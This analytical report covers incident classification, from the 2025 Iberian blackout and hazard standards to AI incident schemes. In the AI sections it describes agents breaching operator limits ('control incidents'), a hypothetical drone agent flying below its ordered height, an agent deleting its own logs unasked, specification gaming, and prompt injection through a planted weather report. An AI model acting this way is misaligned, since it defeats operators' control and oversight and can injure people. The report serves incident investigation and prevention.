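| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power oscillates at 0.63 Hz, mainly in Spain and Portugal | |
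| 12:19–12:22 | Power oscillates at 0.2 Hz across continental Europe | |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW; smaller ones reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW from the smaller plants |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
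| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, fails | |

The three large disconnections removed 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds. Each also reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage for the plants still connected. The Granada plants, for example, had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage at the nearby substation rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

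Automatic load shedding then disconnected consumers in both countries. Power Magazine reports that it worked exactly as designed, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Here the frequency was falling because excessively high voltage was causing generators to disconnect, and disconnecting consumers raised the voltage further.

Even the extreme voltages did not count as an overvoltage violation on the European incident scale. The voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 times its reference value for 16 seconds, and the scale requires more than 30, according to a passage from the final report that the blog gruizlegal (2026) reproduces in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)*. The oscillations did not violate any of the scale's criteria either, and the event reached the highest level only because the power went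 out.

### Did everything work as designed?

Load shedding worked as required, but it is harder to say whether the power plants did. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while the harmonised European range ends at 420 kV. Plants had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. An older plant could therefore disconnect at 435 kV, the top of Spain's permitted range, without breaking a rule. Rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose. The panel recommended requiring small solar units to stay connected during high voltage, which suggests that the existing requirements did not ensure this.

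Other plants seem to have left too early. Red Eléctrica classed the disconnections of these plants as inappropriate:

- the plants behind the Granada transformer, 355 MW;
- a solar thermal plant near Badajoz, part of a group producing 582 MW;
- a photovoltaic plant in the same province, 145 MW;
- photovoltaic generation in Seville, 550 MW;
- a photovoltaic plant in Cáceres, 37.5 MW, whose owner had itself reported a voltage below the legal threshold.

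The evidence is better for some disconnections than for others. At Granada, a protection device on the transmission grid recorded the voltage at the moment of disconnection. The two Badajoz substations had no high-resolution recorders, so Red Eléctrica used slower control-room readings for one and measurements from a different substation for the other. For several plants in Segovia, Huelva and Badajoz, it had no data from the connection point and made no judgement. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, ENTSO-E's panel could not establish the cause of most of the disconnections, but it found that some units had overvoltage settings below the required limits.

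Even the Granada case can be read in two ways. Red Eléctrica infers that the plants' transformer had adjusted to an earlier period of low voltage and reacted too slowly when the voltage recovered. The voltage may have been too high on the plants' side while still within legal limits on the grid's side. If so, the relay correctly protected the plants' equipment, but the installation as a whole still broke the requirement to stay connected. ENTSO-E's slides are consistent with both readings, because they describe many settings as either diverging from requirements or "not aligned with system needs". In this report, a setting that diverges from a requirement is a malfunction, while one that meets the requirement but does not suit the grid is part of an as-designed incident.

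The dispute over conventional plants (gas, coal, nuclear and large hydroelectric) is similar. Spain's Operating Procedure 7.4 required them to control voltage, and Red Eléctrica says that most of them did not absorb as much reactive power as they should have. The panel agreed that some had missed the target, which was to match a reference value at least 75% of the time. But it also found that plants faced no penalty for missing the target, and that the rules did not specify how they should respond to rapid changes. A plant could therefore meet its target over the day and still help little during a rapid change.

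The power companies blame Red Eléctrica. The Energy Institute reported that their association, Aelec, argued that the operator was responsible for having enough voltage control available. The government's findings gave this argument some support. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional units to control voltage on 28 April, and one in the south-west dropped out the evening before. The operator kept another unit running in Andalusia for voltage control, but only until 2 a.m. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) puts the number of units at 11, the lowest of the year, and reports that nearly all performed worse than expected. The operator also switched its shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

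Red Eléctrica's parent company disputed that the planning was wrong, according to Reuters' *Spain's grid operator disputes miscalculation in blackout report* (2025). In *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica defended its calculations as appropriate, assuming every plant met its obligations. It added that operators build grids to survive the loss of one element (the N-1 criterion), or sometimes two, and it counted 12 failures on the day. That count is a weaker defence than it seems because, by Red Eléctrica's own account, each disconnection raised the voltage and caused others, so many of the 12 failures were not independent. Assuming that every plant will comply is also risky if plants have been missing their targets without penalty.

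Each side also holds much of the evidence about its own conduct. An analysis by INESC TEC (2025), a Portuguese research institute, drew on transcripts of conversations between Red Eléctrica and the control centres of Aelec's members. The institute said that a more exhaustive analysis would need information that only Red Eléctrica had. ENTSO-E's panel had significant difficulty getting good data from Spanish distributors and generating companies, according to slides by Gouverneur.

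### Penalties and new rules

In April 2026 Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, opened 20 penalty cases. Infobae's *La CNMC abre expedientes sancionadores por posibles infracciones durante el apagón* (2026) quotes its statement that the cases do not in themselves attribute the cause of the 2025 blackout to the companies concerned. Diário de Notícias' *Regulador espanhol culpa Red Eléctrica pelo apagão de 2025* reported that the regulator blamed Red Eléctrica, which faces a fine of up to €60 million for a "very serious" infringement, and that this would help Portugal claim compensation. That report goes too far, because the CNMC had only opened a case. It had not yet established that the company broke a rule, and a breach would not necessarily have caused the blackout.

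A few days later the CNMC opened 35 more cases, mostly against Iberdrola and Endesa, according to Nació Digital's *La CNMC obre nous expedients sancionadors a 35 empreses per l'apagada*. By December it was preparing its first proposed fines, of up to €600,000 for minor infringements, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). The CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

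The inquiries into causes and the penalty cases were not fully separate. Three CNMC officials and one expert from Red Eléctrica sat on ENTSO-E's panel. The government's committee, which had asked companies for voluntary help, said it could pass what it learned to authorities that could impose penalties, as long as it respected the right against self-incrimination. It asked 67 companies and other bodies for permission to publish their data, and only one agreed without conditions. The possibility of fines would have made companies' lawyers cautious, though there may have been other reasons.

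Spain changed its operating rules long before these cases were ready. On 12 June 2025 it updated Operating Procedure 7.4 to let renewable plants help control voltage, PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reported. Industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy said the law had not previously allowed this. The change addresses the fixed power factor, but not the relays that disconnect plants too early. Red Eléctrica has also kept more conventional plants running since the blackout. It put the cost of this "reinforced operation" at €666 million by April 2026, according to Nació Digital. ENTSO-E's panel recommended going further, with automatic control of shunt reactors, checks of protection settings and a strict upper limit of 420 kV, but its recommendations are not binding.

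### How much proof is enough?

The more likely a search was to detect an attack, the more a clean result should count against one. Suppose investigators put the probability of an attack at *p*, and their search would detect a fraction *d* of attacks and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 10% and the search would catch 95% of attacks, the probability falls to about 0.6%. If the search would catch only half, the probability falls to about 5%, which is too high to ignore after a national blackout. Nobody knows *d* precisely, but investigators can say which systems they inspected, how far back the logs went and whether an intruder could have altered them.

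No search can prove beyond reasonable doubt that nobody attacked. A workable standard is that the search covered the routes an attacker would have needed, the physical account explains every important step, and investigators state what would make them look again. They need to state this because evidence of intent can emerge late. US prosecutors charged a trader with market manipulation almost five years after the 2010 flash crash. By this standard, Spain could reasonably rule out a cyberattack on its central control systems. The case for ruling out an attack on the individual plants is good, but it rests more on the voltages than on the search. Evidence that someone had altered relay settings before 28 April would be a reason to reopen it.

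Ruling out a fault takes a different test from ruling out an attack, because investigators have to check each component separately. For each one, they need the requirement that applied to it, a measurement taken at the point where the requirement applies, and the actual settings. Investigators of the blackout in Spain have found settings that broke the rules, and they lack the measurements for several other plants. So it is inaccurate to say that everything worked as designed, although the permitted voltage range, the fixed power factor and the load shedding did, and all three contributed to the blackout.

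Regulators can adopt safety measures before investigators know whether an attack or a broken part caused an incident. More voltage control makes a collapse less likely whether a badly set relay or a saboteur disconnects the first plant. Spain changed Procedure 7.4 five days before its government ruled out a cyberattack.

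## Naming the category

An investigator who finds neither a broken part nor an attacker still needs a term for the event. The term affects which standard engineers consult and which team takes the case. Car makers have a term for harm without a fault, and medical device makers have one that covers part of this category. Aviation authorities have no such term. American agencies proposed one for AI agents in October 2026.

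### Three standards for road vehicles

The car industry has separate standards for three kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a short circuit that applies the brakes. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks, such as a hacker applying the brakes over the car's mobile connection. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault in the electronics or an attack on them. It addresses "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.

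Some insufficiencies are in the specification, which may, for example, require the car to follow lane markings without covering roadworks that leave two sets of them. Others are in performance, as when a camera works as well as its maker promised but can't pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO calls the circumstance that exposes the weakness, here the low sun, a triggering condition. In these terms, the A320's two-leg rule was an insufficiency of specification, and the wing-low landing on standing water was its triggering condition.

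Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid harm, and then protect against failing parts accordingly. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they look for routes of attack and deal with new vulnerabilities throughout the vehicle's life. Under ISO 21448, they revise the function itself, test it in many scenarios and monitor incidents once the cars are on the road. All three standards are voluntary, but United Nations Regulation No. 155 makes a cybersecurity management system a condition of approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it.

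Hazards that arise without a fault need different remedies from faults. A second camera protects against the first one breaking, but if it is the same type, it has the same trouble with a low sun, as the software company itemis points out. The company adds that a purely fault-oriented analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail, misses hazards without a clear fault pattern.

ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and is used to find departures from it. This practical argument is a good one, since investigators looking for departures from the A320's braking logic at Warsaw would have found nothing wrong.

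ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 overlap because both cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. Ansys, which makes simulation software, gives two examples of such misuse, a driver who suddenly turns the steering wheel in automated mode and one too distracted to notice a collision warning. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse. It is also not meant for functions such as airbags, for which engineers already have trusted methods.

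### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous. The two hazardous areas need work. A draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), labels them Area 2 for known scenarios and Area 3 for unknown ones.

Suppose engineers know that their camera misses pedestrians against a low sun. They can add a radar, switch the function off in those conditions, or hand control back to the driver in good time. If drivers tend to trust the system too much, the engineers can also monitor drivers' attention. They then test again and, if the remaining risk meets a criterion they set beforehand, move the scenario into the known safe area.

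Engineers have to search for unknown scenarios through long test drives, simulation and reports from cars in use. Finding a scenario moves it into Area 2, where engineers can address it, but does not by itself make the car safer. In the 2022 edition, ISO added the section on monitoring cars after release.

Test driving can put an upper bound on how often unknown scenarios are likely to cause trouble, although nobody can count those scenarios. If dangerous events occur independently at an average rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/λ. To be 95% confident that its car brakes needlessly less than once per 10 million kilometres on average, a manufacturer must therefore drive about 30 million kilometres without a single case. The result holds only for roads and weather like those in the test, and a software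 update can make much of that distance irrelevant.

### Aviation's occurrence categories

Aviation authorities code accidents with a taxonomy developed by ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a government-industry partnership that began in the United States. Most of the taxonomy's more than 30 categories describe what happened rather than why. Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) means that an airborne aircraft hit, or nearly hit, the ground, water or an obstacle "without indication of loss of control". System and component failures have separate codes, one for engines and one for everything else. Another code covers security events, including hijacking, sabotage and suicide.

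Analysts can assign several codes to one event. If an engine fails and the pilots then lose control, analysts record both, without having to decide which mattered more. Some combinations are not allowed. Analysts do not use the code for controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) if the pilots lost control, and if someone flew into the ground deliberately, they use the security code instead.

There is no code for accidents in which everything worked. An analyst coding the Warsaw accident would use runway excursion, which applies whenever an aircraft leaves the runway during take-off or landing, and probably the code for windshear and thunderstorms. The only sign that the equipment worked would be the absence of the code for component failure. But that code includes software errors, so an analyst who thought the braking logic was wrong might add it. The accident would count as a runway excursion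 either way, so disagreement about what to call a fault would have little effect on the statistics.

The codes let authorities in different countries pool their accident data and see which kinds of accident kill the most people, including kinds such as CFIT in which the aircraft are usually sound. They impose no duty to report or repair anything. A code that describes only the event does not identify the cause. A misread chart and a confusing display can both lead to CFIT, but they need different remedies.

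### Use error and abnormal use

The international standard on the usability of medical devices, IEC 62366-1, defines a use error as an act or omission by a user that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The standard uses the term "use error" instead of "user error" because the mistake may come from a poor match between the person, the device, the task and the surroundings rather than from carelessness. For example, a nurse who types an extra zero on a confusing infusion pump makes a use error. An unexpected result caused by a device malfunction is not a use error.

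Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer could not reasonably have prevented by further improving the interface. If nurses deliberately silence a pump's alarm because it sounds every few minutes for no reason, the manufacturer would struggle to call this abnormal use, because a better alarm might have prevented the habit.

The distinction determines what the manufacturer has to do. For use errors, it must identify the tasks in which a mistake could hurt someone, design the interface to reduce the risk, and test it with representative users. Abnormal use falls outside this process, although the manufacturer may still need other protections against it. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to call a mistake abnormal, but the second condition limits this because they have to address what a better interface could have achieved as well as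 how the nurse behaved.

The word "misuse" is less reliable. In ISO 21448 it includes a driver's unintentional lapses, such as distraction, while most AI schemes use it mainly for actions meant to cause harm.

### NIST's two categories of AI incident

At a workshop on 14 May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) defines the first, "AI under attack", as events in which someone compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. Examples include model theft and prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds instructions to a model, often by hiding them in text it will read. The second, "misuse or malfunction", covers harm from the use or failure of an AI system without such a compromise.

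The working definition includes as-designed incidents, although the heading "misuse or malfunction" seems to leave them out. Much like the OECD's definition, it covers harm from the "development, use, or malfunction" of an AI system. In their examples, however, Raunak and Cihon list specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its goal but not the purpose, as a malfunction. Yet the boat-racing agent did this by following its specification, and a similar weakness in a car's software would count as a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448.

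NIST's second heading also covers both a criminal who uses a model to help build a bioweapon and a model that encourages a user's delusions. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, divides incidents into unintentional ones, such as user error, and intentional ones, such as data poisoning. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, sorts them by the AI's role, such as an attacker's target or a tool for deceiving people.

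Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, sorts incidents into accidents, security incidents and misuse, and warns that the boundary between the last two can move. If a company's hosted model answers a harmful request it is not supposed to answer, he counts the event as a security incident. The same request could therefore change category when the company adds a guardrail, even if the user and the harm stay the same.

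So far, NIST uses these categories mainly to divide up its own work. According to MeriTalk, the agency plans to update its main guide to incident response with a part on cybersecurity, and possibly another on "misuse, malfunction, or other unintended actions". The phrase "other unintended actions" would cover an agent that does something nobody intended but has no recognisable fault. NIST has set no deadlines for the new guidance.

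### The definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. They define an "SI control incident", in which SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. According to the National Law Review, four conditions have to hold:

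- one or more agents take significant actions;
- the actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, whether "explicit or implicit";
- the operator imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight;
- the actions are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take them.

A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies count actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection or come from a model with an intentional backdoor, which someone has built in so that a secret signal makes the model misbehave.

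The agencies contrast control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, with cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. An event can be both, for example when an AI agent breaks into another company's server. A control incident need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised movements of machinery.

This definition comes closer to naming the as-designed incident than NIST's earlier heading does. Investigators ask whether the agent broke its operator's limits, rather than whether a trained model malfunctioned, which may have no clear answer. They can check for a breach if the operator wrote the limits down. Implicit limits are harder to check, because the operator may not realise it had assumed a limit until the agent breaks it. The definition also leaves out some as-designed incidents. For example,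 a pricing algorithm that pushes up the price of petrol while staying within its limits does not cause a control incident.

Investigators may find the exclusion of prompt injection hard to apply. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an objection from an expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. The expert argues that the agent's intent is often unknown when an incident happens, while the investigator has an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions. The agencies' test does not strictly depend on intent, but it requires investigators to find out whether anyone instructed the agent. That may mean searching every web page and file the agent read, and failing to find an instruction proves little if some of those pages have since changed.

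In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, another security company, adds that the practices mainly address organisations that train or test agents. The organisations that agents broke into in 2026 were doing neither. Both critics have services to sell, but the agencies' own description of the practices' audience supports the complaint. The exclusion leaves a smaller gap than Mitiga's co-founder suggests, because NIST already treats prompt injection as an attack, and guidance on cyberattacks applies to it.

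*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, defends the distinction because different causes may require different investigations even when the visible results look alike. The cause does matter to the investigation, but in the first hour the operator should stop the agent and revoke its passwords and access keys whether or not someone hijacked it. The distinction is therefore more useful for drawing lessons afterwards than for deciding how to respond.

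The label creates no legal duty. The agencies ask organisations to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But the National Law Review expects the definition to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. If a contract required a supplier to report only control incidents, the two sides could dispute whether a hidden instruction had caused the event.

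### Accident, misuse and structure

AI risks were often divided into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, in which a technology changes people's incentives or options. Their historical example is the railways before the First World War, which rewarded whichever country mobilised first and so could make war more likely without any malfunction or misuse.

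Structure can also help explain an accident. Competition may push a developer to shorten its tests, and the product may then fail in a way that longer tests would have revealed. But a label that refers to a whole industry's incentives doesn't assign a duty to any particular company, which may be why incident responders have used it less.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) derives six mechanisms of harm from a review of more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Three are intentional (harmful design, misuse and attacks) and three are not (AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm). Integration harm is an unintended consequence of deploying a system in a particular setting, and it can occur without any error by the system. Hoffmann then checked the six mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents. The database relies on press reports, which favour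 spectacular events, so Hoffmann suspects that it underrepresents integration harm.

### One event under seven schemes

In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI agent to plan flights for a drone that carries blood between two sites. The hospital has told the agent never to fly below 80 metres. A nurse marks a routine delivery as urgent because the two buttons are next to each other. To save time, the agent plans a direct route at 50 metres. The drone follows the route exactly and hits a crane. Falling debris injures a passer-by, and nobody finds a broken part.

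The table codes the case twice, first as if nobody had told the agent to fly low, and then as if investigators had later found that a weather report the agent had read contained an attacker's instruction to fly low. The vehicle and medical standards apply only by analogy.

| Scheme | Nobody told the agent to fly low | A hidden instruction told it to |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle standards | ISO 21448, for the agent and the buttons | ISO/SAE 21434 for the instruction, ISO 21448 for the buttons |
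| CAST/ICAO taxonomy | CFIT | Security event, and also CFIT unless the attacker wanted a crash |
| IEC 62366-1 | Use error by the nurse | Use error by the nurse |
| Raunak and Cihon | Misuse or malfunction | AI under attack |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Control incident, if the breach was significant | Not a control incident |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | Misuse, perhaps with structural causes |
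| Hoffmann | AI failure, perhaps with a failure of oversight | Attack on an AI system |

If nobody told the agent to fly low, the schemes differ on whether anything malfunctioned. NIST's examples suggest that the agent did, while ISO 21448 treats such limits of AI algorithms as functional insufficiencies. IEC 62366-1 also leads an investigator to the nurse's buttons, while the definition of a control incident leads to the agent's permissions. An investigator who used only one of these two could easily miss half of what needs fixing.

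The hidden instruction changes several labels, although the crane, the buttons and the injury are the same. NIST's category changes from malfunction to attack, and the label "control incident" no longer applies. The nurse's use error remains, because that label never depended on the agent's reasons. A height limit in the drone's own software is still the best remedy, because it would have prevented the crash in both versions.

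### One code or several

Giving each incident a single code makes it clear which team should act, and the category totals add up to the number of incidents. If an incident has several codes, each team may wait for another to act. Coders may also add every label that could conceivably apply, until the labels no longer distinguish one incident from another.

Allowing only one code per incident is a problem because someone has to choose it. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 70 involve a use error, 60 a functional insufficiency, and 30 both. Analysts can report all three figures if incidents can have several codes. With only one code each, the count of use errors could be anywhere from 40 to 70, depending on how the coders treat the 30 mixed cases. A new manager with different coding habits could make use errors appear to fall by a third even if safety hadn't improved.

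Giving each incident a single code also works badly for mixed AI incidents. Suppose a hidden instruction tells an agent to copy a file, and the agent then deletes its own logs without being asked. "Uninstructed" applies to individual actions, so the copying was instructed and the deletion was not. The deletion could be a control incident within an attack, but a database with one field for the cause could record only the attack or the control incident. Several mechanisms can operate at once, as Hoffmann acknowledges, and attacks on AI systems often make misuse possible.

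Recording several codes seems better, because an organisation can still put one team in charge, as American law does after an air crash. The organisation should also note how good the evidence is for each code. In the drone case, the hospital could record CFIT and a use error at once, list a control incident as suspected, and change only that entry if the hidden instruction was discovered.

If incident reports recorded the facts as well as a category code, analysts could recode old incidents whenever an agency changed its definitions. Eurasia Review suggests recording the AI agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond them, how this was detected and contained, and who was affected. Participants in NIST's May workshop discussed the need for consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Slides from the workshop, published by NIST,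 describe a planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, on the data that AI incident reports should contain. Work on the standard includes an ongoing comparison of existing schemes for medical devices, consumer products and cybersecurity, as well as the EU AI Act and SB 53.

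## Finding the causes when no part failed

After coding an incident, investigators still have to explain it. They usually work backwards from the harm, asking what led to each event until they reach one they are willing to call the cause. If a strut cracked, the crack is an obvious place to stop, because it departs from the specification and somebody can replace the strut. An as-designed incident has no such stopping point, so investigators have to decide how far back to go.

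### Why inquiries stop at the last person who acted

Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), gives several reasons why investigators stop looking for further causes. They may have reached a familiar kind of event, a departure from some standard, or the first thing they know how to correct. They may also have run out of information, or going further might embarrass the organisation or its contractors.

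When the equipment met its specification, investigators have several reasons to settle on the last person who acted as the cause. That person's act may be the only visible departure from a written procedure, and retraining is an easy remedy to recommend. The information also runs out at that point, as when a flight recorder shows that a pilot turned left but not why. Operators also tend to have less power than the companies that employ them or build their equipment.

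Tracing the causes one step further back can reverse a finding. In 1994 American fighters shot down US Army helicopters over the no-fly zone in northern Iraq. The official report noted that the helicopter pilots had not switched to the radio frequency required in the zone, which made them look partly at fault. According to an independent account that Leveson cites, the pilots were following orders, because the US commander had exempted helicopters from that rule to address a different safety concern.

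Even investigators who agree on the events can disagree about what connects them. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, in Colombia, and its crew asked to fly the approach that used a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart gave the beacon's identifier as R, so the pilot typed R into the navigation computer. The computer took R to mean a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for that one keystroke:

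- the pilot was in a hurry and did not check the new course;
- the other pilot did not verify the entry;
- the chart and the computer used different identifiers for the same beacon;
- the computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest;
- the airline had not trained its crews to expect duplicate identifiers;
- the supplier of the charts had not told airlines how they differed from its navigation database;
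- no international standard covered such databases.

All seven are plausible, and an investigator who stops at the first will call the accident pilot error. Sometimes that is fair, because people do break rules they knew and could have followed. But to tell whether this happened, an investigator has to ask why the act seemed reasonable at the time.

### How CAST works

Leveson's alternative is CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on STAMP, her model of how accidents happen. In this model, safety depends on keeping a system's behaviour within limits, and an accident means the controls were not good enough to do so. A controller may be a person, a computer or an organisation. It acts on a process, receives feedback, and relies on what Leveson calls a process model, its representation of the process's current state. Harm can occur without a broken part if the process model is wrong, or if two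 controllers each act sensibly but their actions conflict. In the Warsaw landing, for example, the A320's computers still registered the aircraft as airborne while it was rolling along the runway.

CAST has nine steps, which analysts need not finish in order:

1. Identify the system and the hazard, meaning the dangerous state that led to the loss.
2. Restate the hazard as a safety constraint. In the fictional chemical plant that Leveson uses for teaching, the hazard is an uncontrolled release of toxic chemicals, and the constraint is that the chemicals must always be under control.
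3. Draw the control structure. It includes everyone and everything responsible for the constraint, from valves and operators to managers and regulators, with the instructions that pass down and the feedback that passes up.
4. List the events immediately before the loss.
5. Examine the physical equipment and find out why its safeguards did not prevent the hazard.
6. Move up the structure one level at a time, and explain why each level allowed the inadequate control below it.
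7. Check communication and coordination across the whole structure.
8. Look for changes that weakened the structure over time.
9. Write recommendations.

The sixth step replaces the search for a culprit. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four things to record for each component: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the circumstances that explain them, and any flaws in its model of the process. Analysts start by assuming that people meant well and had reasons for what they did. If an operator ignored an alarm, they find out how often it had sounded falsely. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, where a gas leak killed at least 2,000 people in 1984, the siren went off 20 to 30 times a week for various purposes, so staff could not tell an emergency from a routine use of the siren.

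Bhopal also shows why the eighth step matters, because a list of the events on the night of the leak would leave out earlier changes at the plant. To save money, the plant had turned off the refrigeration that kept its most dangerous chemical below 5°C. Managers then raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C to match, and staff stopped logging temperatures.

In CAST, analysts move up the structure only where a problem at one level leads them to the next. Leveson describes a case in which an aircraft took off from the wrong runway during construction work, and the pilots' airport maps turned out to be out of date. That led the analyst to the company that supplied the maps, and then to the FAA's procedures for keeping maps current. Someone still has to decide how wide to draw the structure, but the drawing makes that decision visible, so other people can challenge it.

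The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which is common in aviation, is a list of labels at four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. An analyst matches the facts of an accident to the labels. Analysts can then easily count the same kind of error across hundreds of accidents, which a set of CAST diagrams does not allow. But a label such as "skill-based error" describes an act without explaining it, and the highest level is the organisation, so a flaw in an international rule has no obvious place.

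### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 freighter flying for DHL collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The aircraft had been on crossing courses at 36,000 feet, in airspace that the Swiss company Skyguide controlled from Zurich.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns crews of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. The two units exchange data by radio so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS told its crew to climb, and the Boeing's told its crew to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided about 36 seconds later.

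The TCAS instructions were correct and compatible. Leveson notes that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Tracing the chain of events leads back to the Tupolev crew, who did the opposite of their TCAS instructions, or to the controller, who was late.

In a CAST analysis, the hazard is that two aircraft come too close. The constraint is that they must stay a minimum distance apart and that, if they come closer than that, the two crews must receive compatible instructions. The table applies the sixth step, and its third column is partly inferred from how people acted.

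| Controller | What it controlled | Belief or assumption | Why the action seemed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tupolev crew | Their aircraft | Descending would take them clear | The controller had told them twice to descend, and their manual put air traffic control above TCAS |
| Boeing crew | Their aircraft | The other aircraft would climb | Their TCAS told them to descend |
| Zurich controller | The distance between aircraft in his airspace | Sending the Tupolev down had solved the problem | He could not see what TCAS had told either crew |
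| TCAS units | Advice to the two crews | The designers assumed that both crews would obey | The two instructions were compatible, and the units had no data on the controller's |
| Skyguide's management | Staffing and equipment in Zurich | One controller could cope at night | Traffic was usually light |
| ICAO and national authorities | Rules for using TCAS | Crews would know which instruction to follow | They regarded TCAS as a backup to controllers |

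The last row matters most for the collision. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation concluded in 2004 that the rules and instructions on TCAS were incomplete, not standardised and partly contradictory. A Tupolev pilot who had read all of them could not have been sure which instruction took priority.

For the seventh step, Leveson reproduces an analysis by a researcher named Wong, which compares the communication links that should have existed that night with those that worked. Technicians reorganising the control room had disconnected the direct telephone line to neighbouring centres and the visual warning of conflicts on the controller's screen. An audible warning was in theory working, but nobody heard it. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call, but the backup telephone system had failed. The second Zurich controller was resting, which managers tolerated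 in quiet periods. The one on duty was switching between two consoles because a delayed Airbus was landing at Friedrichshafen. He did not realise he could ask the technical staff in the room for help. The only complete link left was between the two TCAS units, which could advise the crews but not fly the aircraft.

Leveson also lists the link between the Tupolev's TCAS and its crew as broken, because the crew ignored the instruction. Her explanation ends there, although she warns others against stopping at that point. The contradictory rules explain the crew's choice much better than saying that they ignored the instruction.

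Überlingen was only partly an as-designed incident, because the backup telephone system malfunctioned during planned maintenance and a call from Karlsruhe might have prevented the collision. But the two instructions could conflict without any equipment failing, and the same conflict had already occurred in Japan.

On 31 January 2001, a trainee Japanese controller mixed up two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS then told the 747's crew to climb, but they continued to descend. The other aircraft, a DC-10, was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the 747's evasive dive injured about 100 people on board. Better controller training, which an investigator who stopped at the trainee's mistake would have recommended, would not have settled whether a crew should follow the controller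 or TCAS when their instructions conflict. The Tupolev crew faced the same question 17 months later.

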